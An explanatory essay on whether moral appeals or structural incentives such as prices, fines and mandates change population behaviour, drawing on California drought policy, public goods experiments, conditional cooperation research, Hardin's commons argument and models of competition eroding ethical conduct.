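# Moral appeals and structural incentives: what changes behaviour across a population

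## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Many social problems persist even though most people want them solved. Households in a drought want full reservoirs but keep watering their lawns, and drivers dislike traffic jams but keep driving. Governments, charities and companies often respond with moral appeals, which ask people to act well for moral reasons without changing what people gain or lose by it. Economists call this moral suasion. One school of thought holds that such appeals have little effect on behaviour across a population, and that changes in prices, rules and institutions have much more. This view has roots in eighteenth-century political theory and a large modern literature in economics and psychology. California has tried both approaches on urban water use within a decade.

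### A request and a mandate in California

On 8 July 2021, in the second year of a drought, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Californians to voluntarily cut their water use by 15 percent from its 2020 level. The State of California's *Executive Order N-10-21* (2021) suggested watering the garden one day less a week, fixing dripping taps and keeping showers under five minutes, but set no penalty. Between that July and the following March, CalMatters (2022) reported from state data, towns and cities used 3.7 percent less water than in the same period of 2020. In March 2022, after the driest January to March on record, they used nearly 19 percent more than in March 2020, because people were watering gardens that rain would normally have watered. By the time Newsom withdrew the request in March 2023, the saving had reached 7 percent, about half the target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Californians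 were asked to cut water use 15% during the drought* (2023). Some of that saving was compulsory, because from June 2022 a regional rule required the agencies supplying about 6 million Southern Californians to limit outdoor watering to once a week or keep total use under a ceiling.

The previous drought had gone differently. In January 2014 Governor Jerry Brown asked for a voluntary cut of 20 percent from 2013 levels, and Californians cut their use by 9 percent over the eleven months to April 2015 (AFP, *California water consumption drops*, 2015). Brown then ordered a cut of 25 percent, and the state water board gave each local supplier a target of between 4 and 36 percent. Spang, Holguin and Loge added up the monthly reports of 408 suppliers and found that use from June 2015 to May 2016 was 24.5 percent below 2013 levels (*The estimated impact of California's urban water conservation mandate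 on electricity consumption*, 2018).

*Building Drought Resilience in California's Cities and Suburbs*, by Pérez-Urdiales, Baerenklau and colleagues, offers a closer comparison, following the 24 districts of one company, California Water Service. The districts saved about 12 percent under the request and 29 percent under the mandate. During the mandate, the company applied each district's required percentage cut to every customer, charged a penalty to those who missed it, and let customers carry savings over from one month to the next.

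The penalty cannot explain all of the difference. The mandate came later in the same drought, when the need was plainer, and Pérez-Urdiales and colleagues suspected that statewide messaging mattered too, because even districts with low targets saved a good deal. A mandate also communicates the need to save. Heather Cooley, a water researcher quoted in KQED's 2022 article *Amid Ongoing Drought, Californians Are Actually Using More Water*, thought the voluntary request was "pretty garbled" and a mandate very clear about the need. Savings were also harder to find when the 2021 request was made than in 2014, since residential use per person was already 16 percent below its 2013 level and many households had made the easiest savings. Compulsory limits sometimes fail too. In one wealthy district west of Los Angeles, CalMatters reported, use rose steadily despite restrictions, and about half of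 residents regularly exceeded their water budgets.

### Three claims

People draw three conclusions from cases like this one, often without distinguishing them. The explanatory claim is that incentives account for much of how a population behaves. The policy claim is that moral appeals shift behaviour less than structural levers, which are changes in the prices, rules, monitoring, institutions or physical surroundings that a whole population faces. The responsibility claim is that individuals are therefore less to blame for the result.

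The explanatory and policy claims can both be true while the responsibility claim is false. Suppose that a town has no penalty for watering lawns at noon, that most households do it, and that a fine then stops nearly all of them. The lack of a fine explains why noon watering was common, and its introduction explains the fall. This doesn't settle whether a particular householder who knew the reservoir was low did wrong by watering at noon, and some neighbours with the same incentives left their sprinklers off. A conclusion about blame needs a further moral premise that consumption figures cannot establish, for example that nobody is at fault for doing what most people would do in the same position, or that one household's restraint would have made no difference.

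The policy claim also needs its own evidence, because a strong incentive does not always change a population's total behaviour quickly. Two countries provided a rough test in 2026, when the Iran war pushed up the price of oil. India at first held pump prices steady and appealed to the public. On 10 May, Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged people to save fuel by working remotely and meeting online (S&P Global, *India pushes for reduced use of gasoline, diesel*, 2026). *India hikes petrol, diesel prices as economic woes mount* (Kapoor, 2026) described this as an appeal to patriotic responsibility. Officials said they preferred this approach to a steep price rise because passing on the full shock would fall hardest on the poorest fifth of the population, and on farmers, truckers and auto-rickshaw drivers (Rediff, *Govt Defends Soft Approach To Fuel Crisis*, 2026).

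Petrol consumption in May was nevertheless 3.4 percent higher than a year before, and diesel consumption 1.6 percent higher, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's fuel consumption drops 6.5% in May amid price hikes, supply disruption*. 5paisa's *India's June Fuel Consumption Falls 3.7% Sequentially* reports that petrol consumption in June, the first full month after the appeal, was 7.4 percent higher than a year before and 3.2 percent lower than in May. June is one day shorter than May, which accounts for the fall, so daily use did not change. Nobody knows how much petrol Indians would have used without the appeal. Rumours of a shortage had drivers queueing at the pumps in mid-May, but retailers also raised prices by a little over 3 percent on 15 May, which should have lowered consumption. Cooking gas consumption fell by 20.5 percent in May. Supplies were short, but the government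 had also lengthened the minimum wait between bookings from 21 days to as many as 45 in rural areas.

In the United States, petrol prices were 31 percent higher and diesel prices 51 percent higher in the months after the war began than in the same months of 2025. Davis (2026), in *Is the U.S. Using Less Gasoline and Diesel?*, found no sign of a decline in consumption of either fuel, although 44 percent of adults in one poll said they had cut back on driving. Davis attributes the flat totals to how little most people can do in the short run to use less fuel. On this evidence, the policy claim has to specify how large the price change is, how long people have to respond, and what alternatives they have, rather than hold that any price works better than any appeal.

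### Incentives and levers

An incentive is anything that changes the payoff a person expects from an act. It can be money, but it can also be a wait, a nuisance, a risk of exposure or a loss of standing. The longer wait between gas bookings in India was a kind of incentive for households to make a cylinder last. Scott Smith (2015) reported in *Californians cut water without state imposing fines* that California cities cut their water use by 31 percent in July 2015, more than the 25 percent Brown had ordered, before the state had fined anyone. But each supplier had a legal target and had to report to the state every month, and the state published the figures.

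Appeals and structural incentives often aim to change the same behaviour. To save oil, the International Energy Agency recommends slower driving, and tells governments they can either lower the speed limit or run a campaign asking drivers to slow down. Only the lower limit changes what a fast journey may cost the driver.

Many interventions combine several measures. In 2015, a Northern California utility serving about 70,000 people had to cut deliveries by 32 percent. It banned watering between 10 in the morning and 10 at night and paid rebates to customers who replaced grass with drought-tolerant plants or bought efficient washing machines. *Forced water-use cuts made California more waterwise* (Danelski, 2023) summarises what researchers at the University of California, Riverside, found. Customers kept to the permitted watering hours after the mandate ended. Water use rebounded much less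 among heavy users, who had tended to invest in equipment, than among light users, who had mostly let their lawns go brown and then turned the sprinklers back on. Total use in 2019 was still below its 2013 level.

### The four-player game

Saving water in a drought is a social dilemma: each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. The best-known example is Garrett Hardin's overgrazed common pasture. Experimenters study the problem with a simple game played for money. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports a standard version played by 140 students in Zurich.

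Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner. A contributed token pays 0.4 to each of the four, the contributor included, and so produces 1.6 altogether. A player who contributes *g* tokens earns

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

The project is a public good because it benefits everyone in the group, whether or not they helped to provide it. The table gives one player's earnings in the extreme cases.

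| The other three players | Player contributes all 20 | Player keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| each contribute 20 | 32 | 44 |
| each contribute nothing | 8 | 20 |

If all four give everything, each earns 32, and if nobody gives, each earns 20. A lone free rider, who takes the benefit without contributing, earns 44, while the other three earn 24 each. A lone contributor earns 8, while the others earn 28 each.

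In both rows, a player earns 12 more by keeping everything than by giving everything. For each token she contributes, she gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do, or 12 on all twenty tokens. Each token also gives the other three players 1.2 in total. That 1.2 is an externality, a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who chooses it, and a player who counts only her own earnings leaves it out.

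A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. If players care only about their own earnings, full contribution by all four is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise their earnings from 32 to 44 by contributing nothing. The only equilibrium is for all four to contribute nothing, since every contributed token loses its owner money. A player who switched alone to full contribution would drop from 20 to 8. The same problem arises with any number of players, as long as a token returns less than 1 to its owner and more than 1 to the group. A drought has millions of players, and a household that saves a bucket of water gets almost none of the benefit back.

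A moral appeal does not change any number in the table. Suppose instead that an authority can see who keeps tokens and fines them for each token kept. A kept token is then worth 1 minus the fine, while a contributed token still returns 0.4. If the fine is above 0.6, each player does best by contributing everything, whatever the others do. Everyone then earns 32, and nobody pays the fine.

All of this can hold even when players care about each other. Suppose a player values a token in someone else's hands at a fraction *w* of a token in her own. Contributing one is then worth 0.4 + 1.2*w* to her, so without a fine she contributes only if *w* is above 0.5. A player with a *w* of 0.3 cares about the others a good deal but still keeps all 20 tokens. An appeal would have to raise her concern for strangers by two thirds to get her to contribute. A fine of 0.25 per kept token would also be enough,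 provided that it didn't reduce her concern for the others. A wholly selfish player would need a much larger fine. In the Zurich experiment, only 23 percent of the students were committed free riders, who chose to give nothing however much the others gave, yet contributions fell over the ten rounds in all six sessions.

### Knaves, bakers and angels

The idea of writing rules for people who may not behave well is much older than the game. Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* reports an established maxim among political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. The designer should then use that interest to make him serve the public good. Otherwise, on this view, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no protection at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from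 Hume.

Hume thought the maxim was false as a description of people, and remarked that it was strange for something to be true in politics but false in fact. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* likewise points to his repeated observation that people often put integrity before personal advantage. The maxim is a cautious rule for designing institutions, and following it is like fitting a lock in a street where nearly everyone is honest.

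Adam Smith gave a more cheerful account of self-interest in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide dinner out of regard for their own interest, not from benevolence. Smith's tradesmen may have the same motives as the players who keep their tokens, but they act under different rules. A baker who wants a customer's money has to hand over bread, so the price ties his gain to the customer's. In the four-player game, nothing ties a player's earnings to the 1.2 that her token would bring to the others.

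James Madison applied the same reasoning to the people who govern as well as to the public. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he wrote in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. To prevent power from gradually becoming concentrated, he proposed giving the officials of each branch of government the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the others, so that one official's ambition would check another's.

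### The i-frame and the s-frame

The current names for the contrast come from *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023), in which two behavioural scientists argue that their field has given too much attention to individuals. An i-frame view of a problem focuses on individuals' thoughts and behaviour, while an s-frame view focuses on the system of rules, norms and institutions in which they act. An i-frame policy leaves that system roughly as it is and helps fallible people make better choices within it. Moral appeals, information campaigns and most nudges are i-frame policies. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but forbids nothing and barely alters the cost of any option. Taxes, bans and building standards are s-frame policies. Campaigns against smoking have used both kinds, with gruesome pictures on the packet and a tax on the cigarettes.

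Some measures are hard to classify as i-frame or s-frame. Automatic enrolment in a pension scheme counts as a nudge if workers know they can leave, but Chater and Loewenstein observe that it can amount to a mandate with only the appearance of free choice if hardly anyone notices the default. Norms are also hard to classify. They are part of the system by definition, but they consist largely of what individuals expect of one another, so an appeal that permanently changed those expectations would have changed the system. Chater and Loewenstein also write that many s-frame policies miss their intended effect and some backfire, so they do not rank every s-frame policy above every i-frame one.

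## How a moral appeal works in a group, and why its effect fades

A moral appeal doesn't change the payoffs of the four-player game, so it can only work by changing what the players want or what they expect of each other. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, call these a preference effect and an expectation effect. In a preference effect, a player comes to want to give more, whatever the others do. In an expectation effect, her wishes stay the same, but she gives more because she expects the others, who also heard the appeal, to give more. Someone who hears a governor ask for shorter showers may decide that long ones are wrong, or may think that her neighbours will now cut back and that she won't be saving water alone.

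Expectations about others' generosity only affect people whose own giving depends on what others give. A player who always keeps her tokens will keep them however generous she thinks the others are. How much an appeal achieves and how long its effect lasts therefore depend on how many people match what others give, and how closely.

### Conditional cooperators

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, devised a way to measure conditional cooperation. Each of 44 students in Zurich filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one member of each group, whose table determined their actual contribution, so a careless answer could cost them money.

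Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 percent entered zero in every row. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less. Four of the 44 students matched the others exactly. Only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave, so when these students did not match exactly, they mostly gave less.

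Later experiments have found much the same mixture. In *Conditional Cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave.

In the experiment with 140 students, Fischbacher and Gächter combined the table with ten rounds of the ordinary game. Based on the students' tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Another 12 percent gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and 10 percent fitted no category. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so the students had little chance to build a reputation or to reward or punish a particular person. In each round they also guessed what the other three would give on average,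 and earned a little extra for a good guess.

Students' contributions began at about 8 tokens and then fell, as did their guesses about what the others would give. In almost every round, students gave less on average than they expected the others to give.

### Why giving falls even without free riders

To test whether free riders caused the decline by disillusioning everyone else, Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations in which they could change one thing about the players at a time. They first made every simulated player give exactly what she expected the others to give, and revise her expectations as the real students had. Giving stayed at about 8 tokens for all ten rounds, so the way people formed expectations did not cause the decline. When the simulated players followed the students' real tables instead, giving fell much as it had in the laboratory.

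They then gave every simulated player the same average table, under which each contributes about 1 token plus 0.43 for every token the others give. This group had no free riders, yet giving fell at almost the same pace and levelled off only towards the end. Partial matching is therefore enough to produce the decline. When everyone gives a little less than they expect from the others, they all receive less than they expected, so they lower their expectations and give less again, and free riders speed up this process.

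A calculation with invented round numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that each person gives 0.8 of what she expects the others to give, and that her next expectation is 0.4 of the old one plus 0.6 of what the others actually gave. Everyone starts by expecting 12 tokens and so gives 9.6. The next expectation is

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 9.6 = 10.56,

which is 12 percent lower. The same thing happens every round, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. By round ten the expectation is 12 × 0.88⁹, or about 3.8 tokens, and each person gives about 3.

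Now suppose a one-off appeal just before round 6 makes everyone expect the others to give 4 tokens more, without changing how closely people match each other. The table shows what each person expects.

| Round | Partial matching, no appeal | Partial matching, with appeal | Full matching, no appeal | Full matching, with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 12 | 12 |
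| 6 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 12 | 16 |

With partial matching, the extra 4 tokens shrink to 2.4 by round ten. They decay at the same 12 percent a round as the original expectation, because people still give only 0.8 of what they expect. With full matching, people see the contributions they expected and have no reason to revise their expectations, so a single appeal has a lasting effect. More generally, if people give a share *m* of what they expect and put a weight *u* on what they last saw, expectations shrink by a fraction *u* × (1 − *m*) each round. Slower learning slows the decline, but as long as people learn at all, only full matching stops it.

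The real students learned more slowly than the invented ones. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that, in forming a new expectation, students put a weight of about 0.57 on their old expectation and 0.42 on the others' last contributions. Their estimates imply that, during the ten rounds, a student gave about 0.77 of a token more for each extra token she expected from the others, close to the 0.8 in the illustration and well above the 0.43 in the tables. With the estimated weights and a match of 0.8, expectations would shrink by about a tenth each round and reach roughly 5 tokens by round ten.

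A lasting change in what people want would have a much larger effect than a jump in expectations. Suppose an appeal leads each person to give one token unconditionally, in addition to 0.8 of what they expect others to give. Expectations then settle at 5 tokens instead of sinking towards zero, since a person who expects 5 gives 1 + 4 = 5. Each person's unconditional token also helps sustain everyone else's expectations.

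### Five messages in Berkeley

Dal Bó and Dal Bó tested moral appeals on 320 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students played twenty rounds in pairs, changing partners within a group of eight. Each student had 10 points a round to keep or contribute. A contributed point gave 0.7 points to each member of the pair, so a student earned more by keeping it. After round ten, everyone in a group saw the same screen, which the computer had picked at random from five.

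On one screen, students read the golden rule, that an action is moral if it treats others as you would like them to treat you. Another screen had the utilitarian standard, that an action is moral if it maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. A third had a suggestion to contribute everything, but no moral reason for doing so. All three also included a statement that acting accordingly would mean giving all 10 points. On a fourth, students read that, in game theory, rational and self-regarding people maximise their own payoffs, which would mean giving nothing. The fifth was blank.

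| Message | Change in giving, round 10 to round 11 | Change in average giving, rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion without a moral reason | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Self-interest | −0.09 | −1.08 |

Giving nearly quadrupled after the golden rule message, from 1.11 points to 4.38, and doubled after the utilitarian one. Part of the increase was unrelated to morality. Giving rose a little even after a blank screen, as it often does when a game pauses and resumes, and more than doubled after the bare suggestion, perhaps because some students did what they thought the experimenters wanted. The immediate rise after the utilitarian message was not reliably larger than the rise after the suggestion, but over all ten later rounds both moral messages raised giving more than the suggestion did.

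Even so, the moral messages only kept the average from falling below its level in the first ten rounds. By the last few rounds, giving in these groups was no longer reliably higher than in the other groups. The students still remembered what they had read, since 87 percent of all participants could identify their message at the end.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that many students remained willing to cooperate but could respond to a stingy partner only by giving less themselves. In a second experiment, 136 students could give up a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner after seeing what the partner had contributed. Before any message, they gave more than the students who couldn't punish, but their giving still declined over the ten rounds.

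The golden rule message then doubled giving, adding 3.11 points in round 11. In round 20, giving was still 1.93 points above its round-10 level, while in the groups with a blank screen it was 0.26 points below. The initial jump was about as large as it had been without punishment, but this time the effect persisted. Neither the message nor the punishment alone had sustained giving, but the two together did. One explanation is that the risk of a fine gave half-hearted contributors a selfish reason to match their partners more fully. Punishment costs both parties, so the students in this experiment earned $20.71 on average, compared with $23.18 in the first, although they contributed more.

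### Separating wishes from expectations

Two further experiments tested how the golden rule message worked. In the first, the computer chose a message for each of 136 students separately, so members of the same group could see different messages. The students knew that any other member had at most a 50 percent chance of having seen the same message. Those who read the golden rule raised their giving by 1.52 points in the next round, less than half the 3.27-point rise in the original experiment, where everyone in the group had read it. The students had read the same moral reason but were less confident that others had read it too, so expectations about the other members must account for part of the original effect.

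The other experiment held students' expectations of their partners fixed. Of 264 students, 132 were truthfully told that their next partner had seen a blank screen. Half of these 132 read the golden rule and half saw a blank screen. They then played a single round, so nobody could hope to influence later partners. Those who read the golden rule gave 2.10 points more than in the round before, and the others gave 0.26 more. These students had no reason to expect more from their partners, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that the message also changed what people wanted to do.

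The results do not show how much each effect contributes. Beyond the small rise that followed a blank screen, the message added about 1.2 points when the partner might have read it and about 1.8 when the partner certainly had not. If the effects of wishes and expectations simply added up, the first figure should have been at least as large as the second.

### Changing minds and learning what pays

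The decay calculation assumes that people's willingness to match each other stays the same and only their expectations change. Fischbacher and Gächter found some support for this, since students who filled in the table after the ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who filled it in before. But each student filled it in only once. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, asked 134 people in Trento to state their conditional choices in each of ten rounds of a two-player game. Of the 54 who began by exactly matching their partner, only 16 still chose this more often than any other pattern in the last five rounds. Many switched to giving nothing whatever their partner did, and hardly anyone switched the other way. So an appeal may also lose its effect because people become less willing to match each other, which would make expectations fall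 faster than in the calculation.

Others doubt that generosity explains much of the early giving. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, argue that many players start out unsure which choices earn them the most and gradually learn to act in their own interest. In the 237 published games they collected, with 17,940 participants, players on average began by giving 49 percent of what they had, and this fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Giving fell faster in games where a player's own choice accounted for more of the variation in her earnings, which makes the cost of giving easier to notice. In games where giving everything was the most profitable choice for the giver as well as the group, players still started at only 66 percent, which is hard to explain unless many of them were confused.

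Researchers still disagree about how far confusion explains cooperation in public goods games. Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, found that people gave more when playing with humans than with computers, which suggests that they cared who benefited. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling some players which choices would maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on contributions. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 74 percent of participants passed a quiz on the rules but then wrongly answered a question about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give.

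Confusion cannot easily explain why giving rose among the Berkeley students who read a moral message. They had already played ten rounds, and their groups' giving had fallen to between 1 and 2.5 points out of 10, so if they had been learning which choices earned them the most, they had largely learned it by then. The moral message still raised their giving, and over the following rounds it had a larger effect than a bare suggestion did. Renewed attention to their own earnings may, however, have contributed to the fall that followed.

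Conditional cooperation also depends on the stakes. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, had 138 Americans play eight versions of a two-player game online. In each, they said how they would respond to a partner who had already cooperated. Only 13 percent returned the cooperation in all eight versions, 13 percent never did, and the other 74 percent changed their strategy at least once. People were less likely to return cooperation when betraying the partner paid more, and more likely when betrayal would harm the partner more. The share of conditional cooperators, 55 percent in Zurich, is therefore not fixed. A structural change that makes free riding less profitable could turn some free riders into conditional cooperators, so that a moral appeal could influence more people.

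### From student games to large populations

Two large studies outside the university laboratory suggest how widely these results apply. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu report a ten-round public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Incomes there were about $2 a day, and players took home between $3.75 and $11.09. They played in anonymous groups of five that stayed the same throughout.

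Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and groups rarely changed path afterwards, though drops were more common than recoveries. If about 60 percent of players gave more than average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to finish on the high path. Papamichalis and colleagues also estimate that when the others gave more in one round, a player gave more in the next by almost the same amount. That is close to the full matching in the illustration, where a group stays wherever it starts. Under these conditions, an appeal made early enough to push a group over the 60 percent threshold could have a lasting effect, but the same appeal might do little for a group already on the low path. Villagers with more friends were more likely to keep giving, so they may be good people to approach first.

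The longest record comes from a lender in Sierra Leone. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 7,108 borrowers in 1,589 groups for up to five years. Each group, typically of five, was jointly responsible for its loan, and if it failed to repay in full, every member lost access to further credit. A member could therefore gain by paying less than her share and leaving the others to cover the rest. At least one member had done so in 91 percent of the groups the researchers interviewed.

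Cooperation started high with each loan and declined over the monthly payments. When a group qualified for a new loan, staff reminded its members of their responsibilities to each other, and cooperation rebounded although the people and the rules were largely the same. Among groups that continued, the share of the scheduled payment paid within 30 days fell by 0.64 percentage points a month on average and rose by 4.24 points when a new loan began. The rebounds grew larger over the years, but the declines after them became faster.

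Sabin and colleagues think that motivation wore off. Borrowers described fellow members as "relaxed" and "tired of paying", and if members had simply learned that free riding pays, repayment should not have recovered with every new loan. But the reminder came with new money and covered the financial consequences of default as well as obligations to the group, so it was not a purely moral appeal. The evidence supports repeating a request, but also suggests that the effect fades sooner each time.

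None of these groups resembles a state with millions of water users. Burton-Chellew and West found that giving declined more slowly in larger groups, so size alone may not be the main obstacle, although laboratory groups are tiny by comparison. Conditions in Berkeley were unusually favourable to an appeal in other ways. Every student read the message, it named the exact contribution that would count as moral, and the students knew that a computer had picked it at random. A government that asks for restraint reaches only some of the public, often asks for something vague, and may seem to be covering for its own failures. If people doubt that others heard the request or took it seriously, the request loses much of the expectation effect.

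People in a city also can't easily see what others are doing. The students in Zurich learned their group's total after every round, while a householder has to guess. In a drought, she can see the green lawn across the street but not the shorter showers inside the house, so she may conclude that her neighbours are saving less than they are, and save less herself.

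## Why competition removes voluntary restraint

Players in a public goods game stay in the game however much they give, but firms, officials and researchers can often lose their place by showing restraint. A company that pays for cleaner production may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a scientist who checks everything twice may lose a job to one who publishes more. Restraint can then become rarer even if nobody who responded to an appeal changes their mind, because those who practise it lose customers, posts or resources to those who don't. Social scientists call this selection, by analogy with biology.

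A example with invented numbers shows how selection can undo a successful appeal. Suppose an appeal persuades the firms that make 90 percent of an industry's output to permanently stop dumping waste in a river. The remaining firms have lower costs, so their output grows 10 percent a year faster. The restrained firms' share of output falls to 78 percent after 10 years, half after 23 years, and 17 percent after 40 years. If the appeal had persuaded firms making 99 percent of the output, their share would still have fallen to half after 48 years.

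A continuing appeal could do better. If it converted 5 percent of the dumpers' output to restrained production each year, the restrained share would settle at 55 percent. If it converted more than about 9 percent a year, dumping would die out. Competition therefore outweighs an appeal only when dumpers gain share faster than the appeal converts them.

### Conscience and coercion on the commons

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the best-known version of this argument. The herdsmen on his overgrazed pasture face a social dilemma like the four-player game, but Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth. He took from Charles Galton Darwin an argument against asking people to have fewer children. People who ignore the request will have more children than those who heed it, and if children take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer people who would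 heed it. The resemblance needn't be genetic, since upbringing would have the same effect. Hardin concluded that any appeal to restrain the use of a commons works towards eliminating conscience.

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Nobody tries to prevent bank robbery solely by appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility. Parking meters and fines make it expensive for a driver to stay all day without forbidding it. Hardin wrote that people grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. A person who supports such a rule doesn't have to hold back first and be the only one to lose out.

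Population was a poor example for his argument. Darwin thought the process might take hundreds of generations, and many children don't share their parents' views on family size. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, including in many countries that never restricted births. Selection should matter more where people succeed or fail quickly and others closely copy those who succeed, as often happens in business.

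The remedy has difficulties too. In a 1969 reply to Hardin, Beryl Crowe questioned whether a divided society could agree on what to protect, and whether the officials in charge would keep protecting it. Crowe described a pattern in which a public outcry leads to a new regulatory agency, the public loses interest, and the regulated industry gradually takes over the agency. Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that wrote and enforced their own rules.

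### When good conduct costs a firm its customers

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, discussed five practices that people often blame on greed: child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings, and commercial ventures by universities. He argued that competition helps to spread all of them. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices, and its rivals must do the same or lose business. An owner who refuses to hire children and stays in business will still earn less. Shleifer assumed that ethical conduct is like most goods, in that people buy less of it when they are poorer. On that assumption, competition reduces restraint even among the owners who survive it.

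Competition can reward corruption and exclude honest people. An importer who bribes a customs official to charge a lower tariff can undercut honest importers, and since both parties gain, neither has a reason to report it. In some countries, senior officials auction off the posts in which people can collect bribes. An honest candidate could never earn back the price, so the posts go to those who will extract the most. An appeal to these officials to be honest would come after the auction had excluded the people most likely to listen.

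Moral appeals work better on organisations with money to spare than on subcontractors that barely cover their costs. Shleifer thought that protests could stop Nike from using child labour because its famous name brought in extra profit, and that persuasion could slow commercialisation at the richest universities.

Competition can also reward restraint. If employing only adults adds $2 to the cost of a pair of shoes, and enough customers will pay $2 more for them, the manufacturer loses nothing. Staff can also offset the cost by staying with an employer they respect or accepting lower pay. Customers and staff both need to know which firms behave well. Shleifer doubted that customers would do enough, since most want cheap shoes and don't care who made them, and a scrupulous supplier might go bankrupt before public opinion changed. He also expected little from regulation where the state is weak.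 In the long run, though, he expected competition to improve conduct, because it makes societies richer, and people will pay more for ethical behaviour as their incomes rise.

Shleifer described a mechanism and gave examples, but didn't measure how much of any practice was due to competition. Economists also disagree about the theory. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) concludes on theoretical grounds that intense competition does not drive out the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge acts by their consequences. However, it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations, which are likely to practise the most voluntary restraint.

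### A fixed number of places

In some contests, not everyone can succeed, however well they all behave. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) discusses a 1981 example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. But the quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because other students may have written exams like that too. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher allowed only one A.

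If the teacher urges everyone to study, the students may learn more, and somebody may overtake Mary. But the class will still get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs unless the grading rule changes.

Most markets are less rigid, since nobody fixes the number of honest firms in advance. Academic careers come closer to the example, because universities train far more researchers than they have permanent posts for. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013 (cited in Smaldino and McElreath, 2016, *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*).

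Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of how such competition affects research methods. It contains 100 laboratories, none of which cheat. One in ten of the new ideas they test is true, and journals accept a new finding only if it is positive. A laboratory that takes more care gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. The table applies the model's formulas to three levels of care, for laboratories that detect 80 percent of true effects and do no replications.

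| Level of care (1 to 100) | Studies per 100 periods | False ideas that test positive | Papers per 100 periods | Papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one. Even if journals accepted every result, it would still publish 1.6 times as much, because it works faster.

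In each period, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a replacement, which copies the founder's methods with occasional small random changes. The first laboratories all have a care level of 75. After many periods, care has fallen close to the minimum and most published findings are false, although no laboratory ever changes its own methods.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check each other's results, and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for a new finding. Care declined more slowly, but it still fell to its lowest level when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version of the model, careful laboratories could do better on average once replication was common, but the highest scorers were careless ones that had escaped detection. Top scorers start new laboratories in the model, so a good average was not enough for the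 careful ones to survive. A system that rewarded adequate work, instead of selecting the best publication records, might have a different outcome.

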